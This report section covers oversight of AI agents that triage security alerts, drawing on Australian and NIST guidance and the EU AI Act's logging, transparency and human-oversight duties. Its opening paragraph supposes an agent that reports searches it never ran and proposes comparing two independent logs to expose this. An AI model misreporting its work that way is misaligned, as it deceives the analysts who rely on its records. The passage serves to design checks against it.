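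A triage agent needs to record its searches and verdicts. It can send these to a separate program that keeps an append-only record, like AIDA's. The SIEM should keep its own record of the searches it receives. Comparing the two records would reveal any search that the agent reported but never ran.

### What official guidance asks for

The 2025 guidance on SIEM and SOAR systems covers missed attacks as well as false positives. The agencies warn that security teams may come to rely on a system's alerts and so fail to notice what it misses, and that people can mistake a failed query for one that found nothing. The SOC should have a process for noticing when a machine stops sending logs. The agencies advise most organisations to wait until they have a working SIEM and an experienced team before automating responses.

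The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published further guidance in May on using AI in cyber defence. It advises organisations to test a tool in their own environment before they use it, rather than rely on vendors' claims and demonstrations alone. The tests should include noisy data, incomplete information and malicious activity. Organisations should then watch for a decline in accuracy and rehearse what to do if the tool fails. The agency suggests asking vendors how much the tool changes the rate of missed attacks in real use, how its design discourages analysts from trusting it blindly, and whether they can reconstruct its decisions after an incident.

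The same guidance includes an example of a SOC whose AI triages alerts and suppresses false positives. The organisation gradually gains confidence in it, and analysts respond faster. The example doesn't mention anyone checking the suppressed alerts, so that confidence could be misplaced. The guidance also recommends limiting autonomous actions to narrow, approved and reversible ones. Closing an alert is reversible, but in practice only if something prompts a person to look at it again.

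The agency guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is stricter. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to configure them to stop and pass uncertain cases to a person. It also says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person must approve an action. Under this advice, an agent could probably collect evidence for analysts, but closing alerts unsupervised is hard to describe as low-risk.

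In the United States, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) makes AI-enabled cyber defence one of three focus areas. NIST released it as a preliminary draft for comment. None of these documents is a law, and the Australian-led guidance sets no maximum share of attacks that a system may miss.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main duties on transparency and oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Article 13 requires them to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output, and to come with instructions that state how accurate they are. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the systems, override their output, stop them, and remain aware of the tendency to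 rely on them too much.

These articles cover much of what an audit of closed alerts needs. But a provider could still state only overall accuracy and leave users unaware of a high miss rate, as System A shows. People also can't override a verdict on an alert they never see.

Most purely defensive triage tools probably fall outside these duties. Annex III of the Act lists safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and important digital networks, among its high-risk uses. Under Recital 55, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, though recitals only guide interpretation and are not binding.

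A security tool may still be high-risk under Annex III if it is intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour or performance. A tool that gives managers a risk score for each employee might qualify, but one that only checks whether someone has stolen an employee's password is unlikely to. Separately, Article 50 requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That could apply to an agent that messages employees to ask whether a login was theirs.

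The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.
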